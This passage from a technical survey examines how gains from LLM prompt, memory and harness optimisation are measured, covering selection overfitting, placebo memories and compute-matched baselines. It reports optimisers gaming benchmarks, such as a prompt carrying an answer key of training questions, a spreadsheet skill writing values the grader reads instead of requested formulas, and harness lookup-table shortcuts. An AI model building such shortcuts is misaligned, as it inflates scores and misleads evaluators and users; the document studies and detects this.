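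The formula assumes fresh problems, so within a loop it applies only to the first round. Hu and Tang compared it with 21 first-round adoptions on 16-problem sets, after allowing for the extra bias from adopting only apparent improvements. The average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0. The match was much looser within individual settings. On Banking77, for instance, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a prediction of 7.0.

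In later rounds, the current instruction has already been selected for its score on the same problems, so that score is probably partly luck. For example, an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% might get 12 of the 16 selection problems right, or 75%. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% would be a real improvement, but it would have to get at least 13 right to replace the current instruction. If its luck is independent of the current instruction's, it has about a 13% chance of doing so.

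Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would explain why measured gains over a previously selected instruction were too high by only 5.2 points on average, when the model predicts 9.7 for fresh problems. They did not isolate the cause, and later rewrites may share some of the current instruction's luck.

Even when each adoption adds a smaller error, the errors add up because each one carries over into the next instruction's score. With 16 problems, average inflation relative to the starting instruction was 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the second half of the run. With 256 problems, it ended at 1.7 points. Reusing a large test set need not do much harm. Recht and colleagues found that image models kept almost the same ranking on new images after a decade of tuning on ImageNet.

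Drawing new selection problems every round to avoid this inflation may make the final instruction worse. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with 64 problems per round, the loops adopted twice as many rewrites and finished with a held-out gain of 14.4 points instead of 21.3. When most rewrites are harmful, each new set of problems is another chance for one to score well by luck. An inflated score for the current instruction may keep some of them out, because a rewrite has to beat it to be adopted. That comparison had only three runs per condition, and the runs with new problems also produced fewer valid rewrites.

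### Stricter rules for adopting a rewrite

Another idea is to demand stronger evidence before adopting a rewrite, and *PACE* (2026) proposes doing this with a rule that works like a series of bets. The rule starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the stake on the rewrite at each problem where only one of the two versions is right. If the rewrite is the one that is right, the stake is multiplied by 1.5, and otherwise it is halved. At the usual 5% error level, the loop adopts the rewrite when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins, more than a 16-problem set usually provides.

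The 5% limit applies to each decision, not to a whole run, so 20 decisions about useless rewrites could lead to one false adoption on average. The limit also holds only for a single rewrite tested on fresh problems. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of four rewrites before the test, or reusing the problems, removes the guarantee.

They tested three other rules over complete runs:

- McNemar's test adopts a rewrite only if it rescues significantly more problems than it spoils.
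- Select-then-confirm picks the winner on one half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
- The pilot-calibrated gate uses an earlier, carefully measured run to learn how good rewrites usually are. It then adjusts each measured gain for luck and adopts the best rewrite only if its adjusted gain is positive.

For single decisions made with 16 fresh problems, a stricter rule for adopting rewrites helped. The average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision by the pilot-calibrated gate raised it by 0.28. The gate did better mainly because it adopted rewrites less often, in 8% of decisions compared with 44% for the greedy rule.

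None of the rules beat greedy choice over complete runs. With 16 problems, the gate finished 2.1 points behind on average (95% interval from 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead) and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind. McNemar's test did worst on TREC, where it missed 7 to 12 points of real gain. It adopted three rewrites in 16 runs there, against the greedy rule's 41. A strict rule can block large early improvements along with harmful changes. The greedy rule may also become stricter on its own as the current instruction's score inflates.

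### Counting the answers that change

Two studies from October 2026 compare selection scores with held-out results for other optimisers. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on tests of law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. They counted the answers that each edited prompt changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and called the total "churn".

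On a legal task with 49 test questions, one edited prompt corrected eight answers and made nine others wrong, a net loss of one. The same prompt had gained 12 percentage points on its validation set, or three more correct answers out of 25. If answers on that set changed at the same rate (17 in 49), the standard error of the gain would also be about 12 points.

Some results would change even without an edit to the prompt, but perhaps not many. In one check on 42 instruction-following questions, scoring the same prompt again changed only one result, while an edited prompt in another run changed ten.

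Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on the test. About two thirds of the gain therefore carried over to unseen questions of the same kind. Three of the 12 runs with a validation gain lost accuracy on the test, each by one question.

Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference between validation and test results. Nine of the runs chose the prompt with the best validation score, and their results average 8.0 points on validation and 6.7 on the test. The other eight returned the last prompt, yet their averages are further apart, at 7.8 and 3.4 points. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because all eight runs that returned the last prompt used the same solver model.

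Another likely cause is that GPT-5 also read validation questions and their answers while revising the prompts. Mitra and Mahmud showed how strong this effect can be by giving an earlier version of their optimiser the test questions as feedback. Accuracy on those questions reached 95%, compared with 73% when the optimiser did not see them.

### Comparing a gain with what luck could produce

The second study, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026), tested GEPA and SkillOpt on two open models. SkillOpt edits a document of advice, called a skill, that the solver model reads before each task. It accepts an edit only if the edit raises the score on a selection set. The tests were MATH-500 and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different paragraphs.

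They estimated how large a gain luck alone could produce with a best-of-k null test:

1. For each selection problem, subtract the starting version's score from the chosen candidate's score.
2. Subtract the average of these differences from each one, so that the overall gain becomes zero.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random and take the average. This stands for one candidate with no real gain.
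4. Repeat step 3 for k candidates, where k is the number that the optimiser scored on the whole selection set, and keep the highest average.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 20,000 times, and compare the real selection gain with the results.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the solver model, the results were as follows, in points:

| Run | k | Selection gain | Median gain from luck | 95th percentile from luck | Test change |
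|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |

Both MATH-500 runs gained 6 points in selection, but only GEPA's gain was larger than luck would usually produce, and only GEPA's carried over to the test. SkillOpt made 20 attempts on 50 problems, so luck could plausibly account for a gain of that size. The simulation is only a rough guide because it treats candidates as independent, and real edits often resemble each other.

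A gain that passes the test may still not reflect better mathematical ability. GEPA's MATH-500 prompt corrected 18 test answers. In 12 of them, the model had previously run out of space before giving a final answer, and in the other six it had given the right answer in a format the marking program rejected.

The other solver model, Qwen3.8-27B, had the sharpest reversal. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt accepted one edit out of 20, and the selection score rose from 62.0 to 77.6. The score is F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. On 500 held-out questions, F1 fell from 82.2 to 78.9, a loss of 3.2 points when calculated before rounding (95% interval 1.4 to 5.1).

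Luck in choosing among 20 edits probably doesn't explain a selection gain of 15.6 points. Giummarra and colleagues did not run the null test for this model, but in the matching DeepSeek run luck alone rarely produced a gain of more than 9 points. The starting score was also 20 points lower on the 100 selection questions than on the test. A random sample of that size would very rarely differ so much, so conditions during the search may have been different. The accepted skill included a warning never to return an empty response, so it may have repaired a fault that was rare in the final test. An earlier run of the whole search produced a different skill, which lost only 0.3 points.

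### Measuring the gain on unused problems

The solution is to measure the gain on problems that were not used to choose the candidate. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of one winning prompt from the average accuracy to expect from running the whole search and using whichever prompt it returns.

SIREN starts with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a new pool of problems. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure their weighted accuracy. The resulting confidence intervals are valid for that shortlist and weighting rule, but not for a new search. In the main experiments, the weights are also nearly equal. For example, two candidates that score 80% and 70% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The weighted accuracy can therefore be closer to the shortlist's average than to the accuracy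 of the prompt a user would adopt.

Hu and Tang's simpler remedy is to score only the starting and final instructions on problems never used for selection. With 64 such problems, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection problems uses to score candidates. Across 151 of these loops, the reported gain averaged 10.8 points too high, and the new measurement removed that bias.

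A single estimate is still imprecise. Its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, but the average true gain in these loops was only 6.2 points. Doubling the number of unused problems to 128 reduced the error to 4.4 points. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take a few hundred unused problems.

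## Deleting, replacing and shuffling what was learned

A fair test on unused problems measures a gain but doesn't identify its source. If a prompt contains both general advice and a list of answers, either could have raised the score. A content intervention separates their effects by changing the learned content while keeping the solver model, problems, tools and computing budget the same. If deleting the answers doesn't lower the score, the gain did not depend on them.

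Comparing the prompts an optimiser wrote is not enough to separate the effects of good and bad content, because the two tend to build up together. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) examined seven versions of one agent's prompts and found a correlation of 0.83 between the number of stored answers and the selection score. But the optimiser had added useful rules along with the answers, so the correlation cannot show which of the two helped.

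### Finding suspected answers

Someone first has to read the artefact and mark whatever looks like a stored answer, such as a date or name that belongs to one training problem, or a whole question copied word for word.

Software can do part of this work. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) penalises prompts that overlap heavily with the reference answer. The penalty missed prompts that gave only the conclusion, so the method also rejects any prompt containing a phrase that typically introduces an answer. Both checks depend on surface wording, so a reworded answer could pass them.

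A language model can also do the reading. *AgentGrad* (2026), a method for optimising the prompts of several cooperating agents, writes a critique of each example and then turns these into general advice. Its checking model found correct answers in 11.5% of the 973 critiques and in none of the 312 pieces of general advice. Even so, 3 of the 48 finished prompts contained material from particular problems, possibly because the optimiser also received worked examples.

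Finding an answer in a prompt does not show that the answer helped the solver model, which may ignore it or may have known it already.

### What each replacement can rule out

The researcher then compares the intact artefact with altered versions. Each comparison counts against a different explanation:

| Altered version | If it scores lower than the intact one, this counts against | What remains open |
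|---|---|---|
| Suspected answers deleted | The rest of the text being enough | The deleted text may have taught a format as well as answers |
| Contents blanked, files left in place | Merely having a memory tool being enough | Any text of that length might help |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Extra length being enough | The irrelevant text may do harm of its own |
| Learned content from another task | General advice and layout being enough | The wrong notes may mislead, and the right ones may hold an answer or a method |
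| Learned pieces shuffled so that they no longer match | The right vocabulary and layout being enough | An answer inside a single piece survives the shuffle |

In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 50% of its tasks with a blank memory, 53% with irrelevant text of equal length, 61% with notes from another task and 70% with its own notes. If the replacements do no harm, 3 points of the gain come from having any text in memory, 8 from what the two sets of notes have in common, and 9 from content specific to the agent's own notes.

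Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, express this as the share of the memory's benefit that a replacement recovers:

recovery = (score with the replacement − score without content) / (score with the correct content − score without content)

In the example, notes from another task recover 11/20, or 55%. Tiwari and colleagues applied the formula to video models, whose memories consist of vectors, and got very different results:

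- Some models predicted what a camera would see when it returned to a place. A generic memory built only from training data recovered essentially the whole benefit on two datasets and about 70% on a third.
- WorldMem generates video of the game Minecraft. A memory from the wrong place in the same recording recovered 94% of the benefit, and one from a different recording and landscape recovered 44%.
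- SAM 2 tracks objects through a video. Replacing the memory of one object with that of another cut its accuracy score from 0.926 to 0.182.

Comparing performance with and without memory could not have told these systems apart. In the first case, recovery fell from 102% to 1% as the researchers made the replacement less like anything the memory had produced in training. Those models apparently needed a typical memory rather than the correct one. The same replacement test would suit soft prompts and MemGen's vectors, which nobody can read.

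None of these comparisons distinguishes a stored answer from a general method, because removing either can lower the score. Telling them apart requires two sets of problems, one whose answers the artefact contains and one that is new. Deleting a stored answer should lower the score only on the first set, while deleting a method should lower it on both.

### The answer key in a research agent's prompt

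Lumer and colleagues ran tests of this kind on an agent that answers questions from a fixed collection of news articles. One part of the agent plans and writes a report, and another searches for sources. GEPA rewrote the prompts for both parts, with GPT-5.4 as the solver model and GPT-5.5 proposing the changes. Each report earned a mark between 0 and 1:

mark = a × (0.25 × links + 0.30 × relevance + 0.30 × support + 0.15 × numbering)

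Here a is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. The next three terms are the shares of citations that have a working link, that are relevant to the claim, and that support it. The last term measures whether the citations are numbered properly. Language models judged relevance and support, and their judgments of support matched a human reader's in 80% of 45 cases.

The training and selection sets had 24 tasks each and the test set had 500, and no topic appeared in more than one set. After the search, Lumer and colleagues also ran the starting and winning prompts on the training questions again, and on new questions about the training topics:

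| Problems | Number | Starting prompt | Winning prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set | 24 | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| Test set, new topics | 500 | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |
| Training questions, repeated | 24 | 0.695 | 0.784 | 0.090 |
| New questions on training topics | 96 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.112 |

The gain on new topics is real, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. It came mostly from better citations. On 200 of the test tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims rose from 53% to 62%, while the share of reports with the right answer rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. Some of the gain may be due to extra computation, since the agent used 32% more tokens per question in a small check.

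Nearly half of the winning prompt, by word count, was an answer key that listed training questions word for word, with their answers and source addresses. One entry, for example, gave the date of a central bank's policy. Memorising therefore looks like the obvious reason the selection gain was so much larger than the test gain.

Lumer and colleagues reject that explanation, mainly because of the results on repeated training questions. If the key were valuable, it should have helped most on those questions, but the gain there was 0.090, close to the gain on new topics and well below 0.202. Accuracy was 92% with either prompt. Some of the stored answers also did not match the benchmark's answers.

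This test is weaker than it looks, partly because each of the 24 questions was run only once with each prompt. If the gains varied from question to question as much as they did on the 500-task test, the 95% interval around 0.090 runs from about −0.04 to 0.22, which includes both 0.079 and 0.202. Only 12 of the questions came from topics whose answers appear verbatim in the prompt, and the gain on those was 0.089, with a wider interval of about −0.09 to 0.27. The key could also add little, because the agent already answered 22 of the 24 questions correctly without it.

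The data split provides better evidence. The key holds answers to training questions, and no selection task shared a topic with those questions, so the stored answers could not have answered the selection tasks. Something else must have raised the selection score, and luck is the obvious candidate. By the selection formula, choosing the best of six equally good rewrites on 24 tasks would overstate the gain by about 0.06 on average. The rest of the 0.123 gap could plausibly come from which 24 tasks happened to be in the set.

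### Deleting the key

Repeating the training questions shows what the whole prompt does for them, not what the key does. For that, Lumer and colleagues deleted the key and two citation examples that contained answers. What remained was a recipe of general rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports the claim. They tested three versions on 100 tasks with new topics:

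| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe minus starting prompt | 0.047 | −0.011 to 0.106 |
| Winning prompt minus recipe | 0.036 | −0.021 to 0.096 |
| Winning prompt minus starting prompt | 0.083 | 0.019 to 0.148 |

On these estimates, the recipe keeps 57% of the gain. Lumer and colleagues conclude that general rules account for most of the improvement and that the key does nothing. The intervals are too wide to establish either claim, since the recipe's gain and the loss from deleting the key could both be zero. If that loss is real, stored answers cannot easily explain it, because the tasks were on other topics. The two deleted examples might explain it, because they also showed the agent how to write a citation. Running the recipe on all 500 test tasks would have narrowed the intervals to about 0.026 either way, which would probably have been enough to tell whether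 the claims hold.

Lumer and colleagues call the recipe a hand-written baseline, but they made it by cutting down the optimiser's prompt. Although a person could have written the same rules, the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have thought of them before seeing GEPA's output.

### Repeating the search and changing the feedback

Two more complete searches produced test gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The average gain across all three searches was 0.107, and all three intervals exclude zero, so the gain on new topics is unlikely to be a fluke of one search.

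The gap between the selection gain and the test gain was much less stable, at 0.123, 0.160 and 0.034. Lumer and colleagues take this as further evidence against memorising, because the amount a prompt memorises should not vary so much. But each search wrote its own prompts, so each could have memorised a different amount. The variation does fit selection noise, since gains measured on 24 tasks would vary by about this much by chance alone.

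A further experiment changed the feedback that GPT-5.5 received. Normally it saw separate comments on links, relevance and support. In one variant it saw only a single overall number. Each condition had two searches, and the researchers measured every resulting prompt on the same 120 tasks with new topics:

| Feedback to the proposing model | Average selection gain | Average gain on new topics |
|---|---|---|
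| Separate comments | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Separate comments, coarser marks | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Separate comments, each report marked three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One overall number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

Lumer and colleagues conclude that gains transfer because of detailed comments. This is plausible, since a model can turn a comment such as "this page does not support the claim" into a rule about checking pages, but can learn little from a score alone. The evidence is limited, though. When the feedback was a single number, one of the two searches found no improvement to adopt, and the other raised the selection score but lowered the test score. If the search that changed nothing counts as zero, the other lost about 0.04, which is within the range of chance for 120 tasks. The experiment supports the idea that detailed feedback helps the optimiser find useful rules, but only weakly supports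 the claim that a single number does harm.

### Blanking and swapping an agent's notes

An agent's memory is easier to delete, replace or shuffle than a prompt because its contents usually sit in separate files. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, studied an agent whose tasks are too long for its input. When the input fills up, the system clears it, and the agent continues from notes it saved earlier. Reinforcement learning had changed this model's weights, so it is not a fixed solver model, but its notes can be tested in the same way.

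The tasks were shopping, repairing code, online-style research and building machine-learning models. At the first clearing, the researchers made three copies of the task's state. They left the notes intact in the first copy, emptied the note files in the second, and replaced the notes in the third with notes of equal length from another task of the same kind. The copies were otherwise identical.

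Blanking the notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points, and swapping them by 11.5. The largest loss from blanking was 29.4 points, in shopping, and the largest from swapping was 16.7 points, in research. Luo and colleagues call the swapped notes "shuffled", although they did not reorder any text.

The agent had the same files and commands in every copy, so the memory tool alone cannot explain its success. The length and general style of the notes cannot explain it either, because the swapped notes were the same in both respects. By the recovery formula, notes from another task restored (14.1 − 11.5)/14.1, or 18%, of the benefit. This difference of 2.6 points on a few hundred tasks could easily be chance. Wrong notes may also have misled the agent, which would hide any help from their general advice.

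These notes described the task in progress, such as what a customer had asked for or which repair had failed. The result is good evidence that the agent used them, but it does not show that a lesson from one task helps on another, which is what most agent memories are for. A test of that would have to swap lessons from earlier tasks. *MedEvoEval* (2026), which simulates a doctor's consultations, has a suitable design. It compares relevant cards from a frozen memory with the same number of cards for mismatched cases.

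Deletion can also exaggerate how much a system needs its memory. In another test, Luo and colleagues allowed the trained agent only one of its usual memory files. Its success rate on shopping tasks fell from 97.1% to zero, partly because it kept trying to write to the forbidden files. An agent trained under the same restriction learned to put its notes in the permitted file. Deleting or altering content in a finished system measures how much that system relies on it, but a system built without that content might lose less performance.

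### Placebo memories

A placebo is content that should make no difference. Comparing a real memory with a placebo controls for any effect of simply having a memory in the input.

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) studied how memories about a user affect the sources that an agent cites, using the sentence "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk" as a placebo. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results, and each run with a memory had a matching run without one.

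Averaged over the models, the placebo memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect on any of five measures. The estimated changes in how often agents cited particular publishers ranged from −2.7 to 2.3 points, and all the intervals included zero. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three citations by 33 to 39 points. Measured against the placebo, the increase was 35 to 37 points, so the content of the memory clearly produced the effect.

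Two individual models appeared to react to the houseplant. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, cited the chosen right-leaning publisher 20 points more often. The study compared six models on five measures, making 30 comparisons, so one or two results of this size would be expected by chance. Hagar measured which sources the models cited, not whether their answers were right, so the study shows how to use a placebo but provides no evidence about capability.

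*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested a placebo on tasks with a right answer by replacing a coding agent's memory with a few sentences about dumplings, sunny weather and a sleeping cat. In 444 runs per model, the success rates of three models were 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points lower than with no memory, and all three intervals include zero. The placebo was much shorter than a typical memory might be, and the benchmark did not match its length to that of the real memory, so the result does not show whether a long irrelevant memory does harm.

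Some placebos do cause harm. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) gave an agent a summary of its situation that had the usual format and length but was filled with invented facts. In all 20 runs, the agent looked up more information than an agent with no summary, by 18% on average. It may have been checking facts that did not fit together. If a study compares a real memory only with a placebo like this, the memory can look useful merely because it does less harm. Including a comparison with no memory guards against that mistake.

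A placebo can also show that a gain has little to do with content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) trained prompts and small weight adapters to help code-writing models repair their own errors, and compared each with a placebo of the same form. For one adapter, the placebo was trained on data in which error descriptions were paired with the wrong cases. In an analysis planned in advance, the researchers could not distinguish the effects of the real versions from those of the placebos. The adapter trained on mismatched errors scored highest of the adapters, though not by a meaningful margin. Any gains in these small models apparently came from the layout of the advice or the prompt to try again, not from the lessons in the advice.

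### Holding the length of the context fixed

Long memories push other text out of the input or make it harder to find. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) kept these effects out of their comparison. Their memories were records of web pages an agent had visited, and they fixed the text of each one before pairing it with any question. The solver model then answered each question twice, once with the memory and once without it, and had the same four unrelated records in its input both times.

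They first compared questions whose answers were in the memory with similar questions whose answers were not. Across 60 memories, scores on the first kind rose by 0.33 more than scores on the second, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46). A memory that contains the answer ought to help, so this confirms that the test can detect a useful memory.

They then stored the same page visits in three forms. A raw record averaged about 9,200 tokens, a summary 320 and a structured note 240. Longer inputs might help or hinder in themselves, so the researchers padded the shorter versions with unrelated records until every input had the same length:

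| Form of the memory | Gain when the original page contains the answer |
|---|---|
| Raw record | 0.35 |
| Summary | 0.04 |
| Structured note | 0.01 |

The raw record's advantage therefore did not come from the length of the input. It seems to have come from the stored answers, because when the researchers shortened the records, versions that still contained the answer gained 0.32 on average and those without it gained nothing. The structured notes were at a disadvantage because their format was designed for lessons about procedure, while the questions required facts.

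A memory should provide stored answers to factual questions. But gains from stored answers give no reason to expect help on questions whose answers are not in the memory, and Yang and colleagues found almost no gain on such questions. In two coding tests, even the raw memories had no measurable effect.

They also had no placebo of equal length, which they acknowledge. One would have helped, because memories changed the solver model's accuracy on individual questions even when they were paired with questions at random. Adding a randomly paired memory corrected 11.8% of the solver's wrong answers and made 14.5% of its right answers wrong. Some of these memories happened to contain the answer, but the rest still corrected 10.1% of wrong answers.

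### Why an intervention needs a noise control

A language model's answer can change for trivial reasons. When Yang and colleagues sent the same 1,124 requests twice, a day apart, 82 of the marks changed. In 10% of cases, moving a memory elsewhere in the input changed whether it appeared to help, hurt or do nothing. If a researcher swaps a memory and some outcomes change, some of those changes may be noise that any edit to the input would have caused.

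The clearest demonstration comes from *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which counted the outcomes that switched in either direction after each change to a robot's memory, as Mitra and Mahmud did for edited prompts. In one test of 193 pairs, 19 successes became failures and 12 failures became successes. The success rate fell by only 3.6 points, although 16% of the outcomes had changed.

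In that test, a simulated robot had to pick out a colour that it had seen earlier, from three or five choices. The researchers altered the stored record in several ways and repeated 388 runs with each version:

| Change to the memory | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| None (exact repeat) | 0% |
| Smallest numerical change the computer can store | 11.9% |
| Another record with the same key fact | 13.1% |
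| Another record with a different key fact | 14.2% |

Someone who had only the first and last rows would conclude that the robot depended heavily on the stored fact. The middle rows show that almost any change would have had a similar effect. The part that belongs to the fact itself is the difference between the last two:

fact-specific effect = share changed by a different fact − share changed by the same fact

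This was about 1 point, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.4.

The exact repeats were too lenient a control because they skipped the routine that installs a new record. The tiny numerical change is a better control for the swaps because both used that routine. However, the installation may have caused some of the 11.9%, so it is hard to say how sensitive the robot is to small numerical changes.

The test also could not show that the robot's memory was useless, because the robot saw the colour again before it chose and so did not need the earlier record. Its success rates, 34% with three colours and 23.5% with five, were close to chance, and the new record reached every decision in only 70% to 83% of the runs.

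Luo and colleagues built ChainBench to check that their method could detect a memory that works. The robot sees which drawer holds an object, performs other tasks, and then has to choose between two closed drawers that look the same. Without a memory it chose correctly 53% of the time, and with shuffled records 51.5%. With the correct records it chose correctly in all 202 cases, and its success rate at the whole task rose from 39% to 74%, the most that its motor skills allowed.

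In a separate test of 401 decisions, a record with a different fact changed every choice, while a record with the same fact changed none, and neither did the tiny numerical change. A simple fixed rule read the records in that test, so the result is weak evidence about learned memories, but it does show what dependence on a stored fact looks like without noise. For a written prompt or memory, the equivalent control is a paraphrase that keeps every fact and is inserted in the same place and by the same procedure as the version with changed facts.

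## Separating learning from extra computation and benchmark shortcuts

Deleting an agent's notes shows whether it depends on them. A learned harness needs further checks, because it can change how often the solver model runs as well as what the model reads. Extra model calls and benchmark shortcuts can both raise a score even if the harness hasn't learned a better way to solve problems.

### What extra attempts can do

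Suppose a solver model has a 60% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, and its attempts are independent. A majority vote over five attempts will be right 68% of the time. If the harness can check each attempt, as it can when code comes with tests, it needs only one success:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts. Real gains are smaller because attempts are not independent. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks gains nothing from trying again. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If the model is right on only 40% of independent attempts, a majority vote over five of them is right 32% of the time.

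The gain from extra attempts depends heavily on how the harness picks the final answer. Wang and colleagues gave three models five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with no change to the harness. The average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3% when each model chose among its own attempts, and from 67.6% to 82.0% when the benchmark's tests were used to choose.

### Building a compute-matched baseline

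A compute-matched baseline gives the original system the same budget as the learned one:

1. Choose a measure of cost, such as model calls, tokens or time, and record each system's average cost per task.
2. Let the original system make extra attempts until its cost matches.
3. Combine those attempts by a rule that would be available in real use. Picking whichever attempt passes the benchmark's tests is fair only if the learned system can do the same.
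4. Score both systems on the same problems.

The result of a comparison can depend on whether compute is measured in model calls or tokens. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) stress in *SkillOpt* that their learned skills add no model calls. But the solver model has to read the finished skills, which are between 379 and 1,995 tokens long, on every task. A baseline matched on tokens would therefore get a little extra budget, while one matched on calls would get none.

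The SkillOpt run on LiveMath used 23.2 million tokens for learning. If voting used an extra 5,000 tokens per question, that total would be enough for voting on 4,640 questions, so a skill that gains no more than voting does would save tokens only after that many uses.

Repeated attempts can nearly match some learned gains but fall far short of others. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared learned skills with repeated attempts under the starting skill, using GPT-5.5 as the solver model. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, which favours repetition. On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, the learned skill raised accuracy by 2.3 points, and repetition came within 0.43 points of the skill's score. On SpreadsheetBench, the skill raised accuracy from 50.2% to 85.8%, and repetition remained 31 points behind. Having the model revise its previous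 answer did not match the skill's gain on either benchmark.

The SpreadsheetBench skill clearly added something that repetition could not, but this isn't necessarily a general ability. A skill that Yang and colleagues trained with SkillOpt on the same benchmark includes a rule to write finished values into cells, even when the request mentions a formula, because the marking program reads only values. The rule helps on the benchmark, but a user who wanted a formula would get values that don't update when the data changes.

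### Splitting a gain into three parts

Harness-Delta Attribution, the method that Ding and colleagues introduced, tests for extra computation and shortcuts together. It scores four systems on the search set, the problems whose results guided the learning loop. These scores are invented:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting harness | 40% |
| Starting harness with the learned harness's budget | 46% |
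| Learned harness with its shortcuts disabled | 55% |
| Learned harness | 70% |

Three differences make up the gain of 30 points:

computation = starting harness with larger budget − starting harness = 46 − 40 = 6

overfitting = learned harness − learned harness without shortcuts = 70 − 55 = 15

remainder = learned harness without shortcuts − starting harness with larger budget = 55 − 46 = 9

These are 20%, 50% and 30% of the total gain. They always add up to it because the two middle scores cancel out.

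An AI agent does most of the analysis by following written instructions. It first tests whether the gain is statistically significant, and stops if it is not. It then proposes a way to match the budget, which a person reviews. Next, it searches the harness's code, prompts and transcripts for shortcuts that bypass the solver model's reasoning, such as lookup tables, fixed answers and rules that match particular strings. It also looks for shortcuts that exploit how the benchmark was made, such as a threshold fitted to its usual answers. The agent disables each shortcut with the smallest change it can make to the harness. A person reviews the evidence for each shortcut and the change that disables it.

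### Why the parts are bounds

Ding and colleagues treat the overfitting share as a lower bound and the remainder as an upper bound, since the agent may miss a shortcut or be unable to separate it from useful code. These bounds hold only if everything the agent disables is a shortcut, because removing sound advice as well would inflate the overfitting share.

The remainder can also include luck. The learned harness scored highest of many candidates on the search set, so its score is probably inflated. When the agent finds no shortcut to disable and no extra computation to match, the whole gain, including any inflation, counts as remainder. The significance test does not prevent this, because it compares the learned harness with the starting harness as if no other candidates had been tried.

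Shortcuts can also distort the matching of compute budgets between a harness and its baseline. Suppose a harness answers 60% of questions from a lookup table and takes a vote over five model calls on the rest. It averages two calls per question, so the baseline gets two. With the table disabled, the harness uses five calls on every question, so the gain that remains without the table includes the benefit of three extra calls.

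The published percentages hide some negative results. Ding and colleagues limit the overfitting share to between 0% and 100%, limit the computation share to what is left, and assign the rest to the remainder. Suppose a gain of 10 points splits into 8 for overfitting, 5 for computation and −3 for the remainder. Ding and colleagues would report this as 80%, 20% and 0%. The −3 means that, without its shortcuts, the learned harness is worse than the starting harness on an equal budget, but readers would see only the 0%.

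### Results across four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of solver model, benchmark and learning framework. The frameworks were SkillOpt; Meta-Harness, which rewrites a harness's code; and AHE, which edits several parts of a harness, including its prompts and tools. The gain on the search set was statistically significant in 21 combinations. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and computation for 14%, leaving a remainder of 32%. Overfitting and computation together accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 combinations.

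Averaging the published shares by benchmark shows how much they differ:

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing code) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% average depends on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 combinations. Giving the four benchmarks equal weight lowers the overfitting share to 44% and raises the computation share to 22%.

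Extra computation is likely to help on CREATE, because its score rewards a large pool of good and varied answers. One Meta-Harness run produced a harness that made 20 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 per question. Given the same budget, the starting harness achieved 49% of the learned harness's gain, and with another solver model it beat the learned harness.

Computation can be matched only approximately when the baseline has to make a whole number of attempts. An AHE run on CREATE raised the average number of calls per question from 1.04 to 2.46, and the baseline got three. Because the baseline had slightly more computation, the 75% share attributed to computation in that run may be a little too high.

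### The ALFWorld controller

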